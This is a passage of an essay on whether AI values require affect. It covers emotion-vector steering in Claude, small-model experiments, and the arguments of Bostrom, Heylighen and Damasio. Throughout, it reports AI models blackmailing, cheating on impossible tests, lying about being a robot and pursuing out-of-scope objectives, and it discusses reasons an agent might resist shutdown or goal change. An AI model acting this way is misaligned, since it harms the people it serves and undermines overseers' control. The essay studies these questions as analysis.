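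In the other experiment, the model had to write programs that passed tests no honest solution could pass. It cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers strongly suppressed the "desperate" vector and about 70% of the time when they strongly amplified it. The widely repeated fourteen-fold increase compares these two artificial extremes, so it doesn't measure how much desperation raises cheating above the model's normal rate. In some runs with the vector amplified, the model cheated while its written reasoning remained calm.

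Different emotions had different effects, so steering did not simply disrupt the model. Adding "angry" increased blackmail at lower strengths, but at high strengths the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to blackmail with. Both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail, so whether an emotion is positive or negative can't explain these results. The preference experiment is better evidence of a good-or-bad signal that affects choice.

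The vectors also differ from a mood in that they track whichever emotion matters for the next few words. The same vectors represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and fictional characters. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for activity that continuously represented a speaker's emotional state, but their best candidate responded to text with little emotional content. They suggest that the model may instead draw on earlier parts of the conversation when an emotion becomes relevant, which could keep its behaviour consistent without a lasting state.

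Anthropic published this study itself, and outside researchers can't steer Claude in the same way because they can't access its internal activity. *Gemotions*, a project on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, repeats the method on Google's openly available Gemma4-31B, so others can check the approach but not the results for Claude.

### Steering smaller models

The other studies of emotion and choice, including Marks and Vollberg's, are preprints by small teams, and none has an independent replication yet. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) steered small models as the models played seven kinds of game, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. They set the games in situations from the board game Diplomacy, the computer game StarCraft II and various jobs. They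 made the steering vectors from people's descriptions of events that had caused anger, joy, fear, disgust, sadness or surprise.

Steering changed the models' choices, but the changes were often unstable. Some models responded weakly, and others did the opposite of what research on humans would predict.

One possible reason is that the steering did not reliably produce the intended emotion. Lin and colleagues tested this by steering one layer at a time in models from the Qwen2.5 family and asking which emotion the model was in. At the best strength, "anger" became the most likely answer for 29 of 88 layers, but "fear" for only seven. In the games they steered several layers at once, usually at lower strengths, so this test doesn't show how well the method worked there. But if steering toward "fear" doesn't make a model act as a frightened person would, that result is hard to interpret.

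### An artificial somatic marker

Glover (2026), in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, tried to build something like a somatic marker. He recorded the emotion-related activity of Gemma 3 1B, a very small Google model, while it processed a description of an experience. When a similar situation came up, he added part of that activity back, which he calls an echo. A stored description gives the model information about what happened, while the echo is meant to restore some of the state that went with it.

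In the first experiment, the model processed accounts of being robbed, bitten by a dog and falling through a floor in a warehouse district, and of pleasant events in a market. It then continued stories set in places that varied in their similarity to the warehouse district. Another of Google's models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated how threatening each continuation was, without being given information about how Glover had produced it. With the echo, threat rose more steeply as the setting became more like the warehouse district, with a slope of 0.80 compared with 0.56 without any memory. A written description of the experiences raised the slope to 1.20, and adding the echo to the description did not increase it further. The description was not purely factual, because it said that the events had been frightening and painful.

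Glover modelled the second experiment on the Iowa Gambling Task, but it was much simpler. The model chose between a blue path on which earlier travellers had been hurt and a red path on which they had travelled safely. It did not have to learn this from wins and losses. He ran 40 trials in each condition:

| What the model received | Good choices |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Echo only | 22% |
| Description only | 52% |
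| Description and echo | 80% |

Glover compares the model that received only the description to a patient with vmPFC damage, who knows which decks are bad but chooses from them anyway. He concludes that the echo turns knowledge into action.

The order of the paths suggests a less interesting explanation for the echo's effect. The model tended to favour blue and whichever path came first. When blue came first, it chose well 10% of the time with the description alone and 70% with the echo as well. The overall averages imply that when red came first, it chose well about 95% of the time with the description alone and 90% with both. So the model nearly always took the first path when it had only the description. The echo may have helped by disturbing this habit and so letting the description influence the choice. Using a vector of the same size for an unemotional concept, such as cooking, would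 test this, but Glover does not describe such a test.

He also tried several strengths for the echo and chose the one at which good choices rose sharply. At that strength, about half of the model's answers turned into unrelated stories. The study has one human author, who credits an instance of Claude with helping to design, analyse and write it. The result is worth following up, but it doesn't show that a model without emotion vectors is like a patient with brain damage.

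### Emotion introduced through words

Other researchers introduce emotion through text, which does not require access to a model's internal activity. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prompted four small models to imagine an emotional scene, such as one that would make someone angry, without naming the emotion. The models then played the four-deck Iowa Gambling Task for 100 turns. The researchers ran each combination of model, prompt and other settings 18 times, using the same sequences of wins and losses for the angry and neutral versions.

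In an earlier experiment on people, happy players improved quickly at the start and sad players more gradually. Ho and colleagues found that induced emotion had no significant effect on the models' choices on average. In some cases, anger made a model less sensitive to penalties or led it to settle on a few decks early. But they tested four models in three set-ups, so a few differences could have appeared by chance.

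The models had rated the pleasantness and arousal of the imagined scenes roughly correctly, so they could identify the emotion in a scene. But they might have done so without being in any state that lasted through 100 turns. In that case, the lack of an average effect would be weak evidence about whether emotion vectors influence sequential choices.

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger effects in a single moral choice. A player divided 30 points between himself and another person. An observer with 10 points could then spend up to nine of them to reduce the first player's earnings to zero. Liu and colleagues compared 1,159 people with 4,068 simulated participants, each of which was GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 or DeepSeek-R1 with a persona to play. The large sample makes the averages precise, but the experiment covers only four models, all now old.

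The models punished more often than people did, and the cost of punishing affected them less. People punished more as the division became more unfair, whereas the models' punishment jumped when the division went from 15–15 to 16–14 and then stayed high. Before choosing, people and models reported the pleasantness and arousal of their emotions on scales from −100 to 100. Among unfair divisions that cost the same to punish, the correlation between pleasantness and punishment was −.73 for o3-mini and −.62 for DeepSeek-R1, but only −.19 for people. GPT-3.5 reported negative emotion even after fair divisions and punished more when punishing cost more.

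To test whether emotion caused the punishment, Liu and colleagues left out the question about emotion for some participants. Both people and models punished more when they had to answer it. The question multiplied the odds of punishment by a factor about 3 times as large in DeepSeek-R1 as in people, and 5.5 times as large in DeepSeek-V3, while its effect on o3-mini was similar to its effect on people. People also punished more after reporting an emotion than after answering a maths question on the same kind of grid.

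This is evidence that asking models about emotion changes their moral decisions, though Liu and colleagues call it causal evidence that emotion guides those decisions. When a model reports a score of −80, that score becomes part of the text it continues, and in human writing an outraged observer usually punishes. The same explanation fits the high correlations. People may also act to be consistent with what they have just said, but there is independent evidence that they feel angry about unfair treatment.

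Marks and Vollberg asked more directly whether a model's reported feelings explain its choices. Ten models rated how they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12, from −50 to 50. The researchers described the ratings with

strength of feeling = β × amount^ρ,

where β sets the overall strength and ρ sets how much larger amounts matter. If ρ is 1, a win of £12 rates 60 times as highly as a win of £0.20. When two of the models rated each amount separately, ρ was between about 0.16 and 0.20. At 0.2, the larger win rates only 60^0.2 = 2.3 times as highly. Most of the models also rated gains more strongly than equal losses, unlike people, who rated them about equally in a similar experiment.

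But when these two models rated all the amounts together, ρ rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, and the stronger response to gains disappeared or reversed. Their choices also showed little sign of a stronger response to gains, and the reported feelings did not reliably predict those choices better than the amounts of money did. The models seem to construct their ratings to suit the question, as people sometimes do, rather than report a fixed internal response. These results don't prove that the feelings and choices came from separate processes, because a choice always involves a comparison and so resembles rating amounts together.

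### Functional affect without a body

If affect is defined functionally, a model that represents one outcome as better than another and chooses accordingly arguably has affect, as the chess program does. The idea that AI systems represent values with nothing like affect is then nearly self-contradictory.

In steering experiments on Claude, changing internal activity associated with human emotions changed both which activities the model ranked highly and how far it went to complete a task. These results therefore matter even to someone who takes "affect" to mean more than a score that steers choice. The evidence from smaller models is weaker. A stricter functional definition of affect that required a lasting state belonging to a single individual would exclude the emotion vectors that researchers have found so far.

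The bodily reading excludes current language models because they have no heartbeat or gut to sense. Their emotion vectors differ from the as-if body loop, which reproduces states of a body that the brain also senses and regulates, because a language model has learned only how people write about bodies. There is still some basis for comparing the two, since the stories used to derive Claude's vectors had to convey emotion partly through bodily sensations, so the vectors may carry information about tight stomachs and racing hearts.

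None of the experiments tests whether these emotion-like states are conscious. Sofroniew and colleagues say that their results do not show that Claude feels anything, and Marks and Vollberg say the same about the ratings they collected. A model trained on human text would produce reports of feeling whether or not it had any, so its reports can't settle the question. Steering doesn't settle it either, because a pattern of activity can change behaviour without being felt.

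### Copying human emotion

All these results might come from the models imitating human text. To predict what a desperate character will do next, a model has to represent desperation and link it to drastic action. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. Sofroniew and colleagues accept that the vectors probably arise this way, but argue that the vectors still matter because the model does its work by playing an assistant character.

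They are right that the vectors' influence is real, whatever their origin. But the origin limits what we can learn about valuing from the models. If a model links desperation to cheating because people write about the two together, it has copied a human pattern, and its behaviour is not independent evidence that valuing requires affect. The same is true of Glover's artificial marker, even if a better experiment confirms its effect.

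It is also unclear whether these states regulate anything. Sodium hunger drives an animal to find salt and fades once the shortage is over. Claude's "desperate" vector behaved a little like this, becoming more active as the model's programs kept failing a test and less active when a dishonest solution passed. Its activity also rose when the model noted how much of its limited token budget it had used. But the same activity would appear in a story about a struggling programmer. No experiment has yet shown that this activity helps keep the model, or anything the model needs, in good condition.

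These experiments also do not show that a model's valuing depends on emotion vectors. Researchers added or subtracted one vector at a time, so their results support only the claim that these vectors influence valuing. To test for dependence, researchers could do the equivalent of a lesion study by removing all the emotion vectors at once and checking whether the model still ranked outcomes consistently and acted on its ranking. For comparison, they would also need to separately remove the same number of non-emotion vectors, because losing that much activity of any kind might damage the model's choices.

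## What follows for AI systems that have no affect

Current language models have no bodies to sense, and nobody has shown that they feel anything. Their emotion vectors may still count as affect on the functional reading. Some writers find this apparent lack of feeling reassuring, because a system that cares about nothing has no reason to seize power. Others find it alarming, because a system that knows what people value without caring about it might behave like one of Damasio's patients, or like a psychopath. If affect keeps people's values steady when they change their minds about the world, an AI without affect might not keep its values through a similar change.

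### The argument that AI has no values to fear

The reassuring argument has two premises and draws two conclusions from them:

- Valuing requires affect.
- AI systems have no affect.
- Therefore AI systems have no values of their own.
- Therefore the fear of a powerful AI with some arbitrary goal is misplaced.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, defends a version that starts from life rather than affect. A living thing continually produces its own parts and dies if it stops. Natural selection has therefore given animals internal checks that reject dangerous actions in advance, as when a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry. Heylighen thinks values come from these checks, and that having a feeling means experiencing a situation as good or bad for one's life.

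A language model doesn't produce its own parts, and data centre staff keep its electricity on. The model does nothing between prompts, and a conversation that seems to upset it leaves no trace once somebody deletes the text. Heylighen concludes that the model has "acquired preferences" but no "inherent values". It can't suffer, and it has no desire for power, because that desire evolved in animals that had to compete for resources.

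Whether the two premises are true depends on what "affect" means:

| Reading of "affect" | Does valuing require it? | Do language models lack it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious bodily feeling | Doubtful, since faces that people barely saw changed how they valued a drink without any change they could report | Probably, since they have no bodies, though nobody can test for consciousness |
| Bodily signals, or the brain's simulation of them | Doubtful, since people with pure autonomic failure chose cards normally, though they may have had simulated signals | Yes |
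| Any internal good-or-bad state that moves choice | Yes, almost by definition | Probably not, since changing such states changed what Claude preferred |

The argument has two premises, that valuing requires affect and that AI lacks it. Both must be well supported under the same meaning of "affect", and none of the three meanings achieves this. The argument looks stronger than it is if "affect" means any good-or-bad signal in the first premise and bodily feeling in the second.

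*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) argues that we can investigate whether AI systems have functional versions of good and bad states without first settling whether those states are conscious. The answer would matter in practice, because nobody would want a hospital to rely on a system prone to something like panic, felt or not. But *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) points out that a system might have no such functional states and only have learned from its training data to respond as if it did. It also leaves open whether joy and anger, which have a bodily component in people, could have counterparts in something without a body.

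Developers could also build systems that do have affect. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) describes an agent with needs of its own, and claims that the agent uses feelings to decide which need to attend to first. If this agent infers its needs wrongly, it moves towards its own destruction, whereas a language model has nothing comparable at stake. The claim about feelings is contentious, because it equates felt experience with a way of setting priorities. But even if the agent feels nothing, its goals come from its own needs, so Heylighen's reassurance about language models would not obviously extend to it.

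A defender of the reassuring argument could say that it is about valuing in the fuller sense. On Scheffler's account, something that can't have emotions doesn't value anything, so if emotions require a body, current language models don't value anything. This is a reasonable use of the word, and it makes the first conclusion easier to accept. But the second becomes harder to reach, because a system could value nothing in Scheffler's sense and still pursue a goal.

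### The orthogonality thesis

The fear of arbitrary goals rests partly on the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulates in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to this thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A system could be very good at all this and use it only to count the grains of sand on an island.

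Bostrom allows some exceptions. For example, a very simple system might not be able to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent. He is also describing which agents are possible, without claiming that one with a particular goal would be easy to build.

Affect seems relevant because of David Hume's theory of motivation, on which beliefs alone can't move anyone to act and some desire is necessary. If desires require affect, a follower of Hume could argue that an AI without affect has no desires and therefore no goals. Bostrom says that Hume's theory would support the orthogonality thesis but that the thesis doesn't presuppose it. He gives three ways in which the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong:

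- Some beliefs may motivate by themselves, but an agent could also have standing desires strong enough to override them.
- A system could become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
- A system could be so alien that nothing in it corresponds clearly to beliefs or desires, and still pursue whatever goal its makers gave it.

The possibility of an alien system matters most here, because a system with nothing like a desire presumably needs nothing like affect either. In that case, Hume's theory doesn't support the inference that a system without affect has no goals. At most, it shows that such a system would not have goals in the way people do.

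Roskies argues that patients with vmPFC damage can judge an action wrong without any motivation to avoid it. If she is right, an intelligent system could presumably do the same, so understanding morality would not guarantee good behaviour. That would support Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but her view of the patients is disputed, and Bostrom doesn't need it. He says that even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, a system might be excellent at planning but lack whatever faculty that understanding requires.

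### Harm without caring

A system can do harm simply by continuing to choose actions that bring some outcome closer and looking for another way when something blocks it. This involves valuing in the thin sense at most. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes agents that pursued a test's objective in ways they recognised were out of scope.

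Bostrom argues that an agent with a goal some way in the future can usually do more to achieve it if it still exists then. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it doesn't want power or survival for their own sake. Heylighen may be right that language models have no evolved urge to dominate, but lacking that urge would not remove a reason that comes from the goal.

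Heylighen has a reply, which is that no real system could work out what best serves a goal by examining all the consequences. In chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are

30^60 ≈ 4 × 10^88

sequences to consider, more than the number of particles in the universe. Outside chess the possibilities are practically endless. An intelligent system therefore needs values to tell it what is relevant, and Heylighen thinks language models pick up those values from human writing along with their knowledge. If so, intelligence and values don't vary independently in these models, and a superintelligent sand counter is unrealistic.

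This is a good objection to an agent that calculates everything, but it is less effective against one that searches selectively, as chess programs do. Chess programs ignore nearly all of those sequences and still beat people, and the values that guide their search concern only the game. Similarly, a sand counter would need to know what matters for counting sand, which might include how people are likely to interfere, but it would not have to care about those people. Also, Heylighen's point about training concerns how language models usually turn out, whereas Bostrom's thesis concerns which systems are possible.

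Training on human text gives models a strong tendency towards ordinary moral answers. Heylighen's example is the unfinished sentence "Killing innocent people is", which a model will almost certainly complete with a condemnation. But people also write about crimes, and an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes chose blackmail even without steering. Completing a sentence about killing is also a much easier test than carrying out a long task in which a harmful step would help.

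Heylighen recognises this danger and imagines an AI that tries to save a user's job by looking for evidence to blackmail the user's boss. He thinks developers can train models to avoid such obvious violations, and perhaps they can. But then people are safe because of the training, not because the model lacks inherent values, so the last step of the reassuring argument fails in his own example.

### Would such an AI resemble Damasio's patients?

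The alarming argument also starts from a lack of affect:

- Patients with vmPFC damage know what is right and sensible, but fail to act on it because they lack normal affect.
- An AI could know human values equally well and have no affect at all.
- Therefore its knowledge would not reliably guide what it does.

Christov-Moore, Reggente, Damasio and colleagues (2023) claim in *Preventing antisocial robots* that current work on artificial empathy overlooks affect and so promotes sociopathic behaviour. Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article from Damasio's university, goes further and suggests that AI may be sociopathic by nature. An AI fears neither pain nor death, whereas human sociopaths at least fear what might happen to them. Damasio told her that an empathic AI would have to act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

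The claim about the patients is only partly true. The experiments don't show that missing affect explains their bad choices, and most patients with this damage still act on much of what they know.

The patients also behave differently from the AI that people fear, which pursues its goal very competently. Elliot was nearly the opposite, and an AI that resembled him would get stuck on unimportant details and abandon its plans. It would be unreliable, which could be dangerous in a hospital, but it would be poorly suited to taking control of anything.

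Psychopaths may seem a better comparison because some of them are competent. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) uses them to argue that an AI only simulates empathy, since a psychopath can win someone's trust and then exploit it without regret. But lack of regret only partly explains the exploitation, because the psychopath also wants the victim's money or a feeling of power. An AI without affect would not be restrained by regret, but it might also lack the selfish motive. The same paper mentions an AI that denied being a robot because lying would help it accomplish its goal. Its motive came from that goal, so the example supports the point about persistent pursuit better than it supports the comparison with psychopaths.

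Both comparisons have a deeper problem. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026), a paper about chatbots that people use for company, accepts that psychopathy in humans separates knowing what someone feels from responding with a feeling of one's own. It adds that we can learn little about language models from this, because a psychopath's emotional machinery is blunted, whereas a language model never had any. This last claim is too strong if emotion vectors count as such machinery, but it points to a real difference.

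Elliot spent over thirty years learning to choose with affect, and then lost much of it when the rest of his brain had already developed to work with it. Similarly, someone who goes blind at fifty may struggle to cross her own kitchen, while someone blind from birth crosses hers without difficulty. The newly blind woman's struggle shows how much she relied on sight, but it doesn't show that crossing a kitchen requires sight. Training shapes all the parts of an AI together without bodily affect, so whatever guides its choices has never depended on a body.

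Like an AI, the two Iowa patients whose brains were damaged in infancy developed without normal affect. But they reasoned poorly about moral questions, which language models answer well. The models learn from billions of documents written by people with feelings, and developers then reward them for good answers. A child with frontal damage has no comparable way to make up for what she fails to learn from being scolded.

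None of this shows that an AI's knowledge will guide its actions. A model might give excellent moral advice and then act against it during a task, because its training rewarded the advice and the task separately. But researchers have to look for a gap between advice and action in the model itself, and can't infer one from Elliot's case.

### Seeing a need and being moved by it

The alarming argument is right that information about other people's needs does not by itself make a system help them. Yoshida and Man (2025) demonstrated this with simple simulated agents in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. In one experiment, an agent with access to food could, at each step, either eat it or pass it to a partner that had no other source. Each agent's energy was either high or low, and high energy had a 10% chance of dropping at each step without food.

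The feeding agent had a "drive", a number that measured how far it was from its preferred state. Its drive was about 0.05 when its energy was high and 3 when it was low, and it earned a reward whenever the number fell. Some agents could also see the partner's energy. For others, Yoshida and Man changed the drive to

total drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive.

Agents whose drive depended only on their own energy rarely shared food, and seeing that the partner was low on energy made little difference. Agents with the combined drive shared often, and those that could also see the partner's energy passed food mainly when the partner needed it.

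The agent feeds a hungry partner because doing so lowers the total drive by 0.5 × (3 − 0.05), or about 1.5. If the agent's own energy is high, missing a meal gives it a 10% chance of becoming hungry, so the immediate increase in drive averages only about 0.1 × (3 − 0.05), or 0.3. Without the partner's term, feeding the partner would cause the same increase with no reduction to offset it. Yoshida and Man had calculated beforehand that an agent interested only in itself should always eat, so this result follows from the design of the game and isn't a discovery about empathy.

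They call the combined drive affective empathy, but it is one extra term in a reward function. No agent had a real body, and there is no reason to think any of them felt anything. The experiment therefore supports affect only on the functional reading. It also suggests that making other people's welfare part of what training rewards is a simpler remedy for an uncaring AI than giving it feelings. Developers already attempt something like this when they reward models for answers that people approve of. But approval, unlike a simulated energy level, can differ from what is good for someone.

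### Giving a machine something to lose

Man and Damasio (2019) propose a more radical remedy in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*. They think an intelligent machine should have an overarching goal of its own, to preserve itself. Living things keep temperature, energy and other internal conditions within safe limits, a process called homeostasis, and feelings express how well this is going. A machine with soft, easily damaged parts and something like homeostasis might come to care about what it does. Crable describes how this could work in software, with internal variables that represent the machine's health and that bad actions would disturb and good actions would steady.

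Self-preservation alone gives no reason to care about anyone else. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, again including Damasio, try to supply one in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025). They argue that a vulnerable agent will try to keep many possible futures open, because a dead agent can't affect anything. Over the long term it can usually keep more futures open by cooperating than by fighting, so it has a reason to protect other agents' ability to act. It may even come to treat reliable partners as part of itself.

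This is a research proposal, with no reported experiment that tests it. Yoshida and Man's results are weak evidence against it. In another of their simulations, two agents moved around a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. Each agent benefited in the long term from keeping its partner alive, but the agents helped each other only when Yoshida and Man added the partner's drive to the agent's own. More sophisticated agents might discover the benefits of cooperation for themselves.

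Even if they did, this kind of care would last only as long as the other party was useful, and people who depended on a much more powerful AI might have little to offer it. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that agents may restrict others when they think one side's gain is the other's loss, but expect this to be a bad long-term strategy.

Man and Damasio's remedy, giving AI a drive to maintain itself, also conflicts with Heylighen's argument that AI won't desire power because it lacks such a drive. Both views might be partly right, since a machine could need some stake in its own condition to work well in an unpredictable place such as a disaster zone. But Bostrom's argument implies that a capable agent will often have reasons to protect itself even without such a drive. Adding one would strengthen those reasons before anyone has shown that care for others comes with it.

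### When a goal no longer fits the world

The remaining argument concerns change over time:

- People's values mostly survive large changes in their picture of the world.
- Affect keeps those values in place.
- AI systems have no affect.
- Therefore the stability of human values is poor evidence that an AI's values would be stable.

If an agent learns that the thing its goal refers to doesn't exist, or exists in a different form, it has to decide what the goal now means. Peter de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), where an "ontology" is the agent's model of what exists.

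His worked example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand in the one at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then learns that the corridor has five places. Its goal gave a value of 1 to the fourth place, 0 to the first three and no value to a fifth, so the goal doesn't settle whether the agent should stand in the fourth place or at the right-hand end.

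De Blanc's method matches each place in the new model to places in the old one, using only what the agent would see there and where its steps would take it. A computer search found that the two ends of the new corridor match the two ends of the old one. The second place matches the old second place, the fourth matches the old third, and the middle one is about equally like the old second and third. The value of a new place is then

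value of new place = sum of (strength of match × value of old place).

The new right-hand end gets 1 × 1 = 1 and every other place gets 0, so the agent goes to the end, as most people would expect. If its goal had been the old third place instead, the middle of the new corridor would be worth about 0.5 and the fourth place would be worth 1.

This method transfers a goal from one model to another without using affect, unless the values in the goal itself count as affect. But de Blanc describes it as improvised, and it isn't practical for large models. It also requires the two models to have nearly the same structure, and they might not after a scientific revolution.

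Bostrom gives another reason to expect stability without affect. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later, so it has a reason to prevent the goal from being changed. This helps when somebody tries to give the agent a different goal, but it doesn't help much in the corridor, where the agent wants to keep its goal and has to work out what that involves.

### Does affect hold human values in place?

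A father might believe that what matters most about his daughter is her immortal soul, and later stop believing in souls. He would probably still be frightened when she is ill and pleased when she comes home, though if her soul was what he valued, he should no longer know what to value in her. His emotions respond to her face and voice, which his new beliefs haven't changed.

If this is how affect stabilises values, it works much like a solution that de Blanc rejects. An agent could avoid ontological crises if its goal referred only to its own inputs, such as a reward signal, because a new theory of the world doesn't change what those inputs are. He notes that humans and other animals partly rely on something similar. He objects that the signal only stands in for the things we care about, and an agent might learn to produce the signal without them, as people do when they take drugs for pleasure.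 A feeling can also persist without preserving anything worth keeping, as when a smoker still craves cigarettes after changing their mind about smoking.

Affect doesn't always resist new beliefs, either. Srivastava's participants could set their anger aside once they knew its source. A man who learns that his friend didn't betray him usually stops being angry with her. Emotions like anger depend on a person's beliefs, so they change when those beliefs change. Pain and hunger depend less on belief, but they are also the least like the values people worry about passing on to AI.

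No experiment in this literature tests whether affect keeps values stable through a change of world view. In the closest experiments, the card game and the fishing game, the options changed in value. Patients with vmPFC damage switched options too slowly in the first game but readily in the second, so the damage doesn't simply make their values less stable. We also know little about how stable human values are. De Blanc says that people face ontological crises and that we should find out how people resolve them. Bostrom says that people often seem content to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those goals are.

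It also matters whether affect determines what a person values or only how strongly. Elliot's case suggests that it affects strength, because he could still say what was worth doing but was much less moved by it. Incentive learning suggests that affect can also set a value, as when a hungry rat learns how good a pellet is by tasting it. Even then, the rat has to recognise the food by some means other than pleasure before it can attach a value to it.

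The same is true of the father. He can tell from his fear that something matters a great deal, but not whether it is his daughter's body, her happiness or her character. If doctors offered a treatment that would save her life but change her personality, he might be terrified of both accepting and refusing it. He would have to think about what he valued in her, much as the agent in the corridor has to work out where its goal now lies. Affect may help by keeping him attached to her while he thinks, but he still has to redefine his goal himself.

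### Could a trained signal do the same work?

If affect mainly keeps a person attached to something, a trained value signal might do the same for an AI. The signal would have to last through the change, respond to the same thing under a new description, and continue to influence what the system does. Emotion vectors in Claude influence choice, but they track whatever matters for the next few words, so they may not last. The connections that produce them do last, because, as Heylighen says, a language model's connections stay fixed after training. The experiments on emotion vectors did not address whether these connections would attach the old value to a new description.

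Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested a related ability in artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits. The digits a network processed could speed up or slow down its learning, so they affected its condition in a simple way. The researchers then changed which labels went with which images, so a network trained to call one shape a seven might now have to call it a two. Networks with this feedback adapted better than those without it, especially when the labels changed fastest.

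The feedback was only an adjustment to a learning rate, so this is evidence that a functional signal can help a system cope when the meaning of things changes. But the network succeeded by giving up its old labels. An agent in an ontological crisis has to revise its model while keeping its values, and a system that adapts too readily might lose those values along with its old beliefs.

Researchers could test this directly by training a model to protect something it knows under one description, teaching it a theory that describes the same thing differently, and checking whether the model still protects that thing. They could then repeat the experiment after weakening the model's value signals or its emotion vectors. If protection failed only when they weakened the emotion vectors, something like affect would be keeping it stable. If protection continued despite weakened emotion vectors, the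 trained value signal would be enough.

Until someone does this, the argument supports only the modest conclusion that the stability of human values gives us no reason to assume an AI's values are stable. It doesn't show that an AI's values are less stable than ours. This conclusion is reasonable because an AI has a different origin from a person and learns differently, so human values would be poor evidence about an AI's even if affect had nothing to do with their stability.
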